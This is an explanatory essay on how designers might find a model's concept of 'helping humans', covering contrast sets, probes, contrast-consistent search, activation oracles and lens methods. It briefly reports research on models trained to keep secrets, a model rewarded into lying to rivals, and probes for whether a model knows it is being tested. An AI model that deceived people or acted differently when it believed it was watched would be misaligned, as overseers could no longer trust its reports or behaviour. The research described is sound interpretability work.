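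| Good luck | The broken lift starts working just as Ben arrives | (0, 1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) |

Each opposite cancels whatever it shares with helping, so each gives a different vector. If "helping" means trying to do someone good and succeeding, the target is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The first three vectors each have a cosine of 0.71 with the target, but the good-luck vector has a cosine of only 0.41. Ben is better off whether Ana or the lift carries the bag, so the good-luck contrast cancels the benefit. A system that valued the good-luck vector might care about trying to help but not about whether the help worked.

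The average of the four vectors has a cosine of 0.72, barely better than the best single vector. Each correlate cancels out in one or two of the contrasts but remains in the others.

Putting all the correlates into one opposite works better. Ben asks Ana to carry up a crate of whisky that his doctor has forbidden. Ana knows this but doesn't care, and she carries it up. Ben is delighted, and the neighbours admire her. The activations are (0, 0, 1, 1, 1), and subtracting them from those of the helping story leaves exactly (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The designers could also take the correlates out of the helping story, for example by having Ana grit Ben's icy steps at night without being asked and without Ben ever finding out.

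With a real network, the designers would need many stories of both kinds, and to write them they would have to decide whether bringing Ben his whisky counts as helping him.

### A thousand concepts and their opposites

In *From Stories to Features* (October 2026), Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues applied this kind of pairing to 1,036 concepts chosen for their relevance to AI safety. They treat a concept and its opposite as a single unit, because contrasting the same concept with different opposites gives different directions. Each pair starts from a one- or two-sentence description. In the description for "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking", one agent works towards the intended goal while another exploits the reward system for credit.

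A language model then invents a setup and writes two stories from it, one for each side, with the same cast and general course of events. For each pair, the researchers combined five languages (English, Mandarin, Russian, Spanish and German), ten genres (including diaries, news reports, fables and speeches), ten setups and two story-writing models. That makes 1,000 stories per side, or about 2 million altogether. The set cost roughly $500, or $0.48 per pair, so contrasting helping with all four opposites in the table would cost less than $2.

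The pairing is meant to fix two weaknesses in the emotion study by Sofroniew and colleagues, which subtracted the average of all 171 emotions from each one. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that because most of those emotions are unpleasant, a vector for "calm" found this way largely measures pleasantness rather than the difference between calm and anxiety, and that its meaning depends on which emotions are on the list. They also point out that stories written independently for each emotion can differ in topic and style.

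They averaged each story's activations, as the emotion study had, and took the difference in means. They did this in six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, each with 8 to 9 billion parameters. They got two very different answers to how many stories a vector needs.

With only eight stories per side, the median AUROC for classifying stories (how often a story with the concept outscores one with its opposite) was already 0.81 to 0.93, depending on the model. But two vectors for the same concept, built from different stories with eight per side, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47.

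| Stories per side | Median AUROC on new stories | Cosine between two separately built vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |
| 1,000, split into halves of 500 | not reported | 0.994–0.995 |

A simple calculation accounts for most of this. Treat each vector as the true difference, of length T, plus a random error of length E that depends on which stories happened to be in the sample. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two random errors are almost perpendicular, so

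cosine between two vectors ≈ T² / (T² + E²)

A cosine of 0.43 means that E² is about 1.3 times T², so more than half of the vector's squared length comes from which stories happened to be sampled. With 16 times as many stories, E² should be 16 times smaller and the cosine should be 0.92 at 128 stories, which is what Scherbakov and colleagues found. For 500 stories, the predicted cosine is 0.98, slightly below the true figure, possibly because the researchers kept the matched stories together in the 500-story comparison but drew the two sides separately in the smaller samples.

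An eight-story vector can still classify well because its error has no consistent relation to the concept. The error adds noise to a new story's score without favouring either side. This would be acceptable if designers only wanted to detect helping. But if they attached value to the vector, more than half of that value would go to quirks of the 16 stories, and a high AUROC would not reveal the problem.

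A contrast set for helping and pleasing might also need more stories than usual. Egoism and altruism, probably the closest pair to helping among those the study singled out, were among the slowest 5% of pairs to settle on a stable direction in every model, as were truthfulness and lying. Pairs tended to settle more slowly when their two sides used similar words. This is a problem for contrast sets, because carefully matched stories about helping and pleasing will share most of their words.

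### Stable but still confounded

Two vectors can agree this closely and still share an error. For example, if thank-yous are equally overrepresented in both halves of the stories, both vectors will contain the same amount of gratitude.

The study contains some evidence of such shared errors. Scherbakov and colleagues built one vector from one writer model's 500 stories per side and another from the other model's 500, and the median cosine between them was only about 0.87. Vectors from random halves of the same size had a cosine of 0.994, so chance can't explain the gap. Some of each model's way of writing about the concept must have ended up in the vector. Changing the writer lowered the cosine more than changing the language (about 0.95) or the genre (about 0.92). It hardly affected classification, though, as vectors built from one writer's stories had a median AUROC of at least 0.993 on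 the other's.

The vectors also worked outside the stories. For each of the 1,036 contrasts, in each of the three model families, the researchers found at least one real conversation or web page that a language model judged to express the contrast clearly. But they looked only at the highest-scoring texts, and the judge found a clear example of the right side of the contrast in only about half of those. They acknowledge that a text may score highly because of a nearby or correlated direction.

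The shared setup probably can't prevent this completely. It fixes the characters and their situation, but a kind act usually leads to different events than an unkind one. For the concept of helping, the instructions to the writer model should also fix the ending, so that Ben says thank you in both stories or in neither.

### Looking for truth without labels

Earlier research tried to use matched pairs without labeling which member of each pair had the concept. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) wanted to tell from a model's activations which statements were true. They gave the model yes-or-no questions, such as whether cats are mammals, once with the answer "yes" and once with the answer "no", so that exactly one version of each was true.

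They called the method contrast-consistent search (CCS). It first subtracts the average activations of all the "yes" versions from each "yes" version, and does the same for "no", so that the words themselves mostly cancel. Then it trains a probe that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ of being true, by minimising

loss = (p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 every time. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 give a loss of 0.0025, two probabilities of 0.5 give 0.25, and two of 0.9 give 1.45.

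Averaged over five models and ten datasets, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The researchers also tried to mislead one model by putting wrong answers in its prompt. The model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's didn't fall. If the method worked for truth, designers might hope to find the concept of helping in the same way and avoid the labelling mistakes described in the last section.

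Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the loss isn't specific to truth. A probe can minimize it by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal. The probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 for questions that have the property, and does the reverse for questions that don't. The two always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero, which is the best a probe for truth could do. A second proof showed that for any CCS probe and any other way of sorting the questions, some probe sorts them that way with exactly the same loss.

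The proofs show that such probes exist, but a linear probe might not be able to represent them, or might not learn them in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and in many training runs it sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. When they added a sentence giving the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's. In a subtler test, the prompt established that Alice always gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted her answers about companies while staying accurate on other topics. The probes differed only in their random starting weights.

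Farquhar and colleagues note that even in the Alice result, the probes may have tracked whether the word "positive" or "negative" matched an earlier one in the prompt, rather than anyone's opinion. They also found that CCS made much the same predictions as principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. They cite Scott Emmons's observation that this simpler method is about 97–98% as effective on the original results. Most of the success therefore came from the contrast pairs rather than the loss.

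### What became of the idea

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes a fix for CCS. Subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference within a pair, the one between "yes" and "no", but the next most prominent difference may not be truth. The fix sorts the pairs into clusters first and subtracts the averages within each cluster, which should also remove the effect of distracting words like "banana" and "shed".

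Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, worked out why CCS had succeeded. The second term of the loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot, and in a well-made set of pairs the intended difference is often one of those directions. They replaced the training with an exact calculation that doesn't depend on random starting weights. In Llama 2 7B, CCS was at least 98% accurate on facts about cities but close to chance on a dataset of logical inferences. They concluded that the datasets on which CCS is unreliable don't isolate a single difference.

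*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer, more successful method. It uses a model to search for a set of labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict each other. On a test of which of two answers is more helpful and harmless, this method beat training on labels from crowd workers. Encouragingly, this suggests that language models already have something like helping as a prominent concept. But the researchers also made up a preference for poems that mention the sun and told the model only to judge which poem was better. The method then did no better than guessing, because the search finds the meaning of "better" that the model has already learned.

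In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested several of these methods on harder data. When statements differed in both truth and political leaning, most methods sorted them by politics, even when the prompt specified truth. Neither training a probe on an easier task with known answers nor combining several methods reliably solved the problem. If the designers gave such a method unlabelled pairs in which the helpful person was also noticeably warmer, it might well return warmth.

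### Automating the contrasts

Someone still has to build the contrast set. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that even CCS needs clear positive and negative cases, and suggests developing methods to build such datasets automatically. In 2026, several groups did this, mostly by having a language model write the examples.

*AutoLexSteer* (Wang, Cowley and colleagues, 2026) lists ways two sets of prompts often differ by accident, such as length, sentence structure, shared words, answer format and how the task is framed. Its prompts are lists of clues to a word, as in a guessing game. For "bank" the clues might be money, finance, teller and account, and for "treasury" they might be money, finance, bonds and reserve. The first two clues are the same, so they cancel, and the difference comes from the other two. A contrast between "help" and "flatter" might share "kind"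 and "friendly" and differ in "rescue" and "compliment".

GPT-4o wrote 500 pairs of lists for each pair of words, and only about a quarter survived four filters:

1. A set of fixed rules removes lists that contain the answer or a near-synonym, that use vague clues such as "thing", or that differ in length by more than two tokens.
2. A second call to GPT-4o checks that the clues fit the right words.
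3. A probe checks that the model's activations distinguish the two sides, with an AUROC of at least 0.70.
4. A final check removes near-duplicates.

The third filter could let artefacts through, because a probe can separate two lists by an accidental difference as easily as by meaning. Abstract words such as "luck" and "ambiguity" generally scored lower on this filter than concrete ones, so "helping" might too. Wang and colleagues found that the resulting vectors pushed a model towards the intended word with little effect on unrelated sentences. But these vectors represent words, and a system can help Ben without the word "help" appearing.

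Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026), in *Retrieval is Enough*, start from the activations instead. They gave a language-model agent a searchable store of 26 million activations with the text around each one. The agent finds the entries most similar to a given activation and guesses what they have in common. It can then write similar texts that lack the suspected concept and take the difference between the two groups' mean activations. For example, if the entries all involved people being thanked for their help, the agent could write thank-you notes for gifts and see what remained after the subtraction. Next, it removes the resulting direction and searches again to check that the theme is gone. On difficult examples that stay on a concept's topic but avoid the concept itself, the method's AUROC was 0.10 higher than that of a model trained to answer questions about activations, but there were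 only two to eight such examples per concept.

Many researchers still use much smaller contrast sets. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) used 50 baseline words for concrete nouns, but for abstract concepts such as betrayal and appreciation they contrasted 20 sentences with 20 others. If those sentences varied as much as the stories in Scherbakov and colleagues' study, two vectors built this way for the same concept would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.65.

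### Pairs for a system that watches and predicts

All of these contrasts use text. For a brain-like AGI that learned from video, the designers could run the same simulated scene twice and change only what Ana does. Cutting both clips before anybody says thank you would make thanks equally rare on screen, but the system's predictions would still differ, which the algebra leaves out. A system that has seen thousands of people thanked for their help will predict thanks as soon as Ana picks up the bag, and that prediction will be in its activations.

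The designers would therefore need scenes in which the system itself doesn't predict thanks, such as one where Ana grits the steps at night. They could check this with a separate probe for thanks, trained on scenes that involve no help, and keep only the pairs where this probe gives similar readings for both versions.

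## Can words alone locate the concept?

Probes and contrast sets need examples that somebody has to write or film. If the system has learned language, the designers could try to skip this work by giving it the phrase "helping humans" and seeing which pattern the phrase activates. They could also train a model to describe a pattern in words.

### What a phrase activates

A child who often hears "dog" when a dog is around can use the word to predict the animal and the animal to predict the word. A learner that reduces its prediction errors will therefore tend to link the two, until either activates the same pattern. Researchers call this language grounding. The neuron that responded to both Halle Berry's face and her written name is an example.

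A phrase also activates patterns for its words and for the speaker. For example, a toy network might have one unit for the words "helping humans", one for somebody speaking, and one for an act of helping.

| Input | Activations |
|---|---|
| A colleague says "I love helping humans" | (1, 1, 0.5) |
| A poster shows the phrase | (1, 0, 0.5) |
| Somebody says the same thing in French | (0, 1, 0.5) |
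| In a silent film, a man pulls a child out of a river | (0, 0, 1) |

The third unit is less active for the phrase than for the film, perhaps because reading about help brings it to mind less strongly than watching it. Designers who recorded only the colleague would get a vector whose cosine with the meaning, (0, 0, 1), is only 0.33. The third unit is the only one active in all four rows, so the designers should vary the language, the speaker and the medium, and keep what stays the same.

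### Turning a description into a target

In *GenRL* (2024), Pietro Mazzaglia and colleagues used phrases to set goals inside a learned world model. Their system worked in four steps:

1. A world model learned to predict what simulated bodies would do next.
2. A separate video-language model, already trained on captioned videos, turned clips of those bodies into vectors. It could turn phrases into vectors of the same kind.
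3. A connector learned to convert a clip's vector into the matching states of the world model. This needed clips from the simulator but no captions.
4. Given a phrase, the system converted its vector into target states, and the agent practised inside the world model until it could reach similar ones.

This is close to what the designers want, because the phrase selects a pattern in the world model itself. But GenRL's tasks were simple kitchen jobs and movements such as running. The connector also produces a target for any phrase, whether or not the world model has the concept. It would produce one for "helping humans" even if the world model had been trained only on single bodies running.

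A simpler approach leaves out the world model and uses a vision-language model as the reward function. In *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Juan Rocamonde and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to kneel by rewarding it when its picture matched a sentence about a kneeling robot. They measured the match with CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions. This suits poses because they are visible, but a robot holding an old man's shopping bag looks the same whether it is carrying the bag for him or stealing it.

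Both systems are now outdated. *FOUNDER* (Yucen Wang and colleagues, 2025) also maps descriptions to states of a world model, but rewards the agent according to its estimated number of steps from the target. *RL-VLM-F* (Yufei Wang and colleagues, 2024) prompts a vision-language model to pick which of two images is closer to a described goal, and trains a reward function on the answers. A judge that can answer questions could in principle take into account whose bag it is. But it would apply its own concept of helping, and the designers would still not have found the one in the agent's world model.

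### Do words and pictures lead to the same place?

Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) tested this one concept at a time in *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*. They took the vector for a word such as "Jupiter" from Gemma 3 4B, which accepts both text and pictures. They then adjusted a plain grey picture until the activations it produced in the model pointed the same way as the word's vector, and asked GPT-5 what the picture showed. If GPT-5 recognised Jupiter, the word's vector must have contained something about what Jupiter looks like.

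Wybitul and colleagues found that words and pictures matched at the first layer, whereas earlier studies had found matches only from the middle layers onwards. When they told GPT-5 which category to expect, it recognised about half of the animals and activities, 70% of the seasons and 30% of the celebrations. (With four seasons, a guess would be right a quarter of the time.) Without the hint, it reliably recognised only animals. Part of the match may come from Gemma's vision encoder, a version of a model that Google had trained on captioned pictures.

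Some of the pictures contained the written word instead of the thing. The method could therefore succeed for "helping humans" by producing a picture of a sign that says HELP, which would show only that the model recognizes written words.

Wybitul and colleagues didn't test anything like helping. The closest category they tested, activities, did fairly well, but famous people, nationalities and tasks for a language model almost always failed. A failure may come from the search for a picture rather than from a mismatch between word and picture. In Gemma, the search failed for almost everything in the middle layers, while a second model, InternVL 3 8B, had no such gap. A still picture may also be the wrong test for an act like helping, which depends on what people want.

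### Asking a model what an activation means

The designers could instead start from a pattern and ask what it represents. Early methods inserted an activation into a language model's prompt and asked the same model to describe it, without training the model for this task. Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt added that training in 2024 with LatentQA. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes it, a language model writes a prompt that gives the target model some attribute, such as talking like a pirate, along with a question about that attribute and the answer. The researchers record the target model's activations on the prompt, then fine-tune a second model, the decoder, to answer the question from those activations.

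Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on about a million more varied examples. Some asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement was true. Others required the decoder to predict the words just before or after the recorded activations. The decoder's prompt contains placeholder tokens, and the researchers add a recorded activation v to the decoder's own activation h at each placeholder:

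h′ = h + |h| × v / |v|

Giving v the same length as h before adding it lets the decoder accept vectors from many sources, including the difference between two activations. Designers could feed the decoder the vector from their contrast set and ask what it means.

The main tests used models trained to keep secrets. One group gave hints about a word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The oracle named the word only 21% of the time, but the best earlier interpretability method managed just 4%. On models that followed a hidden instruction, the oracle scored 59%, compared with 52%. Nobody could have recovered these secrets from the prompt alone, so the oracle must have found information in the activations.

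*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) describes three common problems. Oracles make up details, give answers too vague to be wrong, and may reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, which the researchers call text inversion.

Text inversion is particularly bad for finding a concept. Suppose the model has read about Ana carrying the forbidden whisky up to Ben, and the designers ask the oracle whether she is helping him. An oracle that reconstructs the story can answer using its own concept of helping, even if the model that read the story has no such concept.

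Bauer and colleagues traced some of these faults to LatentQA's training data. Its questions often asked for details that the activations may not contain, which would teach a decoder to guess. Replacing that data and making some smaller changes raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They also found that accuracy can be misleading for yes-or-no questions. On one task, an oracle that usually answered "no" was right only 50% of the time, but its AUROC of 0.83 showed that it did have relevant information.

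Asking repeatedly also helps. On the secret-word task, an oracle reading a single token was right 46.6% of the time. When the researchers kept only the answers on which at least eight of ten attempts agreed, 94.3% were right, but this discarded four fifths of the cases. The filter wouldn't catch an oracle that consistently confused helping with gratitude, because its answers would also agree.

The original LatentQA results may be hard to build on. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method from its released code and trained model.

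### Fluent but unsupported descriptions

Natural language autoencoders, which appeared in 2026, use two models. The verbaliser describes an activation in English, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so it doesn't need questions with known answers.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can contain enough information to identify an activation and still be wrong about what it means. For example, the verbaliser might describe every helping activation as "somebody is grateful" and every grateful one as "somebody is relieved". The reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild both kinds of activation perfectly. Designers who read the descriptions would pick the wrong pattern.

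Some evidence supports the objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Ordinary linear probes were still better at classifying the same activations. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that as reconstruction improved, unsupported claims became more common, even though the descriptions became more useful for making predictions.

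*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses text inversion as its method. The system first reconstructs the source text from an activation, then gives that text to a separate question-answering model. It recovered the gist of texts up to 17.1 percentage points more often than the strongest earlier method. People can read the reconstructed text and spot invented details. But the judgement of what counts as helping would come from the question-answering model, so the method is better for learning what the AI under study was reading than for finding that AI's concept of helping.

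### What a model is ready to say

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper from Anthropic, starts from the words a model might produce. Its method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the activations at the last layer, at the same token and at later ones. The researchers average this over 1,000 prompts:

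J = average of (change in final activations / change in activations at this layer)

The lens multiplies an activation by J, then uses the model's last step to turn the result into a score for every token. A high score for "spider" means activations like this one generally make the model more likely to output "spider", now or later.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider", a word in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing the "spider" vector with the "ant" vector changed the answer from 8 to 6. So the lens can find a concept that the model uses but doesn't output.

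The researchers also examined concept vectors made with Lindsey's "Tell me about" prompts. The part of each vector that the lens could express with a few words accounted for a median of 6–7% of its variance. Yet swapping that part brought the new concept into Claude's five most likely answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the rest of the vector.

Another experiment suggests that some of the rest may track properties the text actually has. The researchers told Claude to imagine that a piece of JavaScript was written in Python. The vector for the word "python" rose by several standard deviations, but a probe built from real code, with the verbal part removed, hardly moved. In four tests of this kind, the instruction moved the probe by no more than about one standard deviation, while examples that really had the property moved it by three to six. The reverse also happened when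 a past-tense sentence strongly activated the probe for tense but the word "past" stayed far down the lens's list.

A model can therefore have one representation of the label and another of the thing. If "helping humans" works the same way, a system that valued only the label might accept a plan it had described to itself as helping. Valuing only the representation of the thing might not affect its plans much. On 90 questions like the one about the spider, swapping the verbal part of a concept's vector produced the new concept's answer 61% of the time, while swapping the rest did so only 28% of the time. The designers might have to find both parts and check that they agree.

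This division may be less sharp in a brain-like AGI. Claude acts by producing words, which the researchers suggest may be why it reasons with such verbal representations. A system that also moved a body might plan with representations that no word expresses.

### When one word isn't enough

The Jacobian lens has one vector per token, so it has no vector for "helping humans". At best it would list "helping" and "humans" separately, and it would give the same list for humans helping a robot.

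The Anthropic researchers propose a partial fix, the template lens. Claude writes passages that would naturally continue with a given word or phrase but stop just before it. The researchers average the activations at the end of those passages, subtract the average for other words, and multiply the difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix, much as one would to build the best linear detector. For "helping humans", many of the passages might come from charity leaflets and company mission statements, since people rarely use the phrase while helping someone carry shopping upstairs.

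In August 2026, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, introduced a cheaper method, Concept Lens. Their example is a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model should work out "black hole" before it answers "event horizon", but a one-token lens finds only "black". Concept Lens proceeds in two stages:

1. It gives the model the original text and a likely first token, such as "black", and lets it propose complete phrases.
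2. It tells the model to remember one of the phrases, then has it read an unrelated sentence about Paris being the capital of France. The activations on that sentence, minus their usual values, become the phrase's vector. The method then scores how well this vector matches the original activation.

The activations are read on the Paris sentence, so the tokens being measured don't include the words of the phrase. To test the vectors, Gong and colleagues split single-token words such as "airport" into two pieces, "air" and "port", and checked whether the resulting vector matched the model's usual vector for the whole word. The right word ranked first among 500 candidates in 98.0–99.8% of cases, compared with at most 66.8% when they averaged the vectors of the two pieces or used only the first piece's vector.

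On 2,400 sentences like the one about black holes, the method put the right phrase among its ten best readings an average of 36.6% of the time across five models. The average was 54.5% with a newer lens, the R-lens, and 21.7% with the template lens. Most failures happened because the model never generated the right phrase as a candidate. When the researchers supplied the phrase, the success rate ranged from 80.2% to 98.8%, depending on the model and the lens.

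The second set of figures matters more here, because the designers already know which phrase they are looking for. The method may also work for abstract phrases. In one example, "humour or irony" ranked third when a remark was sarcastic and 4,930th when the same words were sincere, though this example was chosen to illustrate the method. Gong and colleagues also acknowledge that a model might answer a question without representing the intermediate concept they expected. Even if "helping humans" ranked in the top ten, nine other phrases would too, and one of them might be "thanking people".

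### Where words fall short

Some concepts have no word. At some tokens, the Anthropic researchers couldn't make sense of the lens's top words, and they don't know whether these were noise or reflected concepts without a one-token name. The precise target from the last section, trying to do somebody good and succeeding, has no word either. "Helping" is too broad, because in the ordinary sense it includes bringing Ben his whisky. The designers could describe the target in a sentence, but a description that long would probably evoke a composite thought, which Byrnes's plan can't use.

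Common words have the opposite problem, because they mean too many things. "Helping" can also mean a portion of food, but the Jacobian lens has only one vector for the token, averaged over every kind of context. Adding "humans" rules out that meaning, but in a system trained on a lot of text about AI, "helping humans" may be linked more to chatbot slogans than to neighbours helping each other, just as "coherent extrapolated volition" mostly reminded Byrnes of blog posts.

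The model that processes the words may also differ from the one used for planning. In GenRL, the video-language model and the world model were trained separately, so the first could contain a concept of helping that the second lacked. Byrnes's proposed AGI would avoid this by learning language in the same world model it uses for planning.

Using an oracle on that AGI would require labelling scenes again. Today's oracles start as copies of the language model whose activations they read, so they can already use words and interpret much of the activations' format. An AGI's world model might offer no such starting point. The designers would then have to train a decoder on recorded activations paired with correct answers from the labelled scenes, and retrain it as the world model kept learning.

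## Which observations can tell the concept from a correlate?

Byrnes raised the most obvious objection to his own 2023 plan. The units that respond when somebody in a video says "human flourishing" might represent a person saying the words, or even a person saying them in a YouTube video. He replied that designers should study when the units are active and what they connect to before editing the value function.

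He was particularly concerned about the video problem. The AGI has to end up treating the real world, but not the videos, as real. That might require training it in a robot body, which could leave its developer behind competitors.

Byrnes didn't specify which situations the designers should check, how many they would need, or what result should make them reject a candidate. Work on language models gives partial answers.

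### What else could the pattern represent?

The designers can start by listing rivals, which are other things that a pattern found on examples of helping might represent. For "helping humans" they include:

- the word "help", or somebody saying it
- a feature of the examples, such as being on video or the style of the model that wrote them
- something that often comes with help, such as thanks, smiles or an object changing hands
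- pleasant scenes in general
- a neighbouring idea, such as pleasing someone, obeying them or appearing to help
- a combination, such as "help or flattery"

Pleasantness is a correlate that is easy to overlook. In *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026) used directions for eight emotions, including joy, gratitude and disgust, in two small Qwen models. They trained a classifier that received only a text's scores along those directions, and it sorted tweets into positive and negative with 88.66% accuracy in one model and 90.70% in the other. Scores for specific emotions evidently contain a lot of information about whether a text is positive or negative, and a score for helping might too.

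The tests can succeed only if the world model already distinguishes helping from its correlates. One reader of Byrnes's plan argued that someone who can't tell a genuine smile from a pained one can, in practice, care only about upturned lips.

### Why examples never settle the matter

The philosopher W. V. Quine described the general problem in 1960. A rabbit runs past, a speaker of an unknown language says "gavagai", and a visiting linguist writes down "rabbit". But the word could also mean "rabbit parts that are still attached" or "a brief stage in a rabbit's life". Pointing at more rabbits won't show which meaning is right, because the parts and the stages are there whenever a rabbit is.

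Jerry Fodor's disjunction problem, from the 1980s, is that if a mental symbol means whatever activates it, it can never be applied by mistake. For example, a symbol might become active when someone sees a horse, and also when they see a cow on a dark night. We would like to say that the symbol means "horse" and that the person mistook the cow for one. But under this definition, the symbol means "horse or cow on a dark night", and the person made no mistake. Similarly, a pattern in an AI that responds to help and sometimes to flattery might represent help and sometimes respond to flattery by mistake, or it might represent "help or convincing flattery".

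Fodor's answer was that cows activate the symbol only because horses do, while horses would activate it even if cows didn't. The designers can test something similar by giving the system more information. If the pattern is no longer active once a scene shows that the flatterer is after Ben's money, the system had probably mistaken flattery for help. If it stays active, flattery may be part of what the pattern represents.

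Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced a very clear case of this kind of ambiguity in language models. In the experiment, a model is told a secret number, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite answer. With an ally, the true number and the answer the model should give are always the same. A probe trained on those trials to read the true number might therefore be reading the answer instead. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. With a rival the two are always opposites, so for any such probe

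AUROC for the answer = 1 − AUROC for the truth

One version of Gemma 2 9B had learned, through rewards, to lie to every rival. On its rival trials, the probe's AUROC for truth averaged 0.006 over three training runs. It got nearly everything backwards, as a probe for the answer would. The model still had the information, because a probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000. (The second probe had more training data, and since the prompt stated the number, it may only have read a stored copy.)

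Jayabahu compared two probes in Llama 3.1 8B that were both 100% accurate on new trials with allies, so more ally trials could not have distinguished them. On the same set of trials with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

The designers can't exclude every rival concept, but they only need to exclude those that a learning system could plausibly have acquired and that would make it act differently. Quine's alternatives hardly matter in practice, because anyone who protects attached rabbit parts also protects rabbits. For each rival that does matter, the designers can look for a situation where either the rival or helping applies, but not both.

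### 149 random examples or one built for the purpose

Such situations may be rare in ordinary data. Suppose a pattern for gratitude gives the same reading as a pattern for helping in 98% of natural cases. The chance that n random examples contain no disagreement is 0.98ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the designers need

1 − 0.98ⁿ ≥ 0.95, which gives n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.98 ≈ 148.3

so they need 149 examples. If the two patterns agree in 99.9% of cases, they need 2,995.

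The designers might still not notice a disagreement when one appears. On average, 149 examples would contain about three disagreements, so a pattern for gratitude would match the designers' labels about 98% of the time. Most researchers would be pleased with that score and dismiss the three errors as noise.

A single scene built for the purpose could also distinguish gratitude from help. Suppose Ana grits Ben's icy steps at night and he never finds out. She has helped him, but he isn't grateful to her. If the pattern is active in this scene, it doesn't represent gratitude alone. Real readings fluctuate, so the designers should use several scenes. For example, if the reading from each scene is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority vote over nine scenes is right 98% of the time.

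### Four scenes for one correlate

The gritted steps don't exclude a pattern that represents "help or thanks". To exclude it, the designers also need a case with thanks but no help. This table shows how four possible patterns would respond to each combination of help and thanks, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive.

| Scene | Helping | Thanks | Help or thanks | Help and thanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
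| Ana carries Ben's shopping and he thanks her | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ana grits Ben's steps and he never finds out | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben thanks Ana for a compliment | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ana and Ben wait for a bus | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most natural data falls in the first and last rows, where all four patterns give the same readings. Their readings differ only in the two middle rows. Balanced contrast sets use scenes like those in the middle rows to build a vector, but the designers need to test it on scenes that weren't used to build it.

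Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, applied this four-way design to probes meant to detect whether a model represents that someone is testing it. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages. But benchmark questions have a rigid format, such as multiple choice, so Devbunova added ordinary requests rewritten in benchmark format and test questions phrased as conversation.

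| Prompt | Usual training: share the probe called a test | Training on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Conversational test questions | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe had learned to recognise the format. Length and formality can't explain the result, because Devbunova had matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and chat messages, and rewriting the chat messages in an academic tone had almost no effect.

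The evidence that training on all four kinds fully fixes the problem is weaker than it looks. The conversational test questions and the ordinary chat each came from a single dataset, so the new probe may partly be detecting which dataset a prompt came from. Devbunova also tested only Llama 3.1 8B and acknowledges that some prompts were only stand-ins for the real thing.

Cases built to tell a concept from a correlate can be flawed. At first, some of the rewritten multiple-choice requests accidentally included answers, and the probe misclassified only 55–70% of them as tests. Once Devbunova removed the answers, the figure rose to 94–95%, so the flaw had made the probe look better than it was.

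### Changing one number in a sentence

The most tightly controlled tests change almost nothing in the input except its meaning. In their study of emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues used a sentence in which a user has just taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, for back pain. They varied only the number of milligrams, from safe to dangerous, and found that the emotion vectors' activations at the colon before the model's reply changed with the dose.

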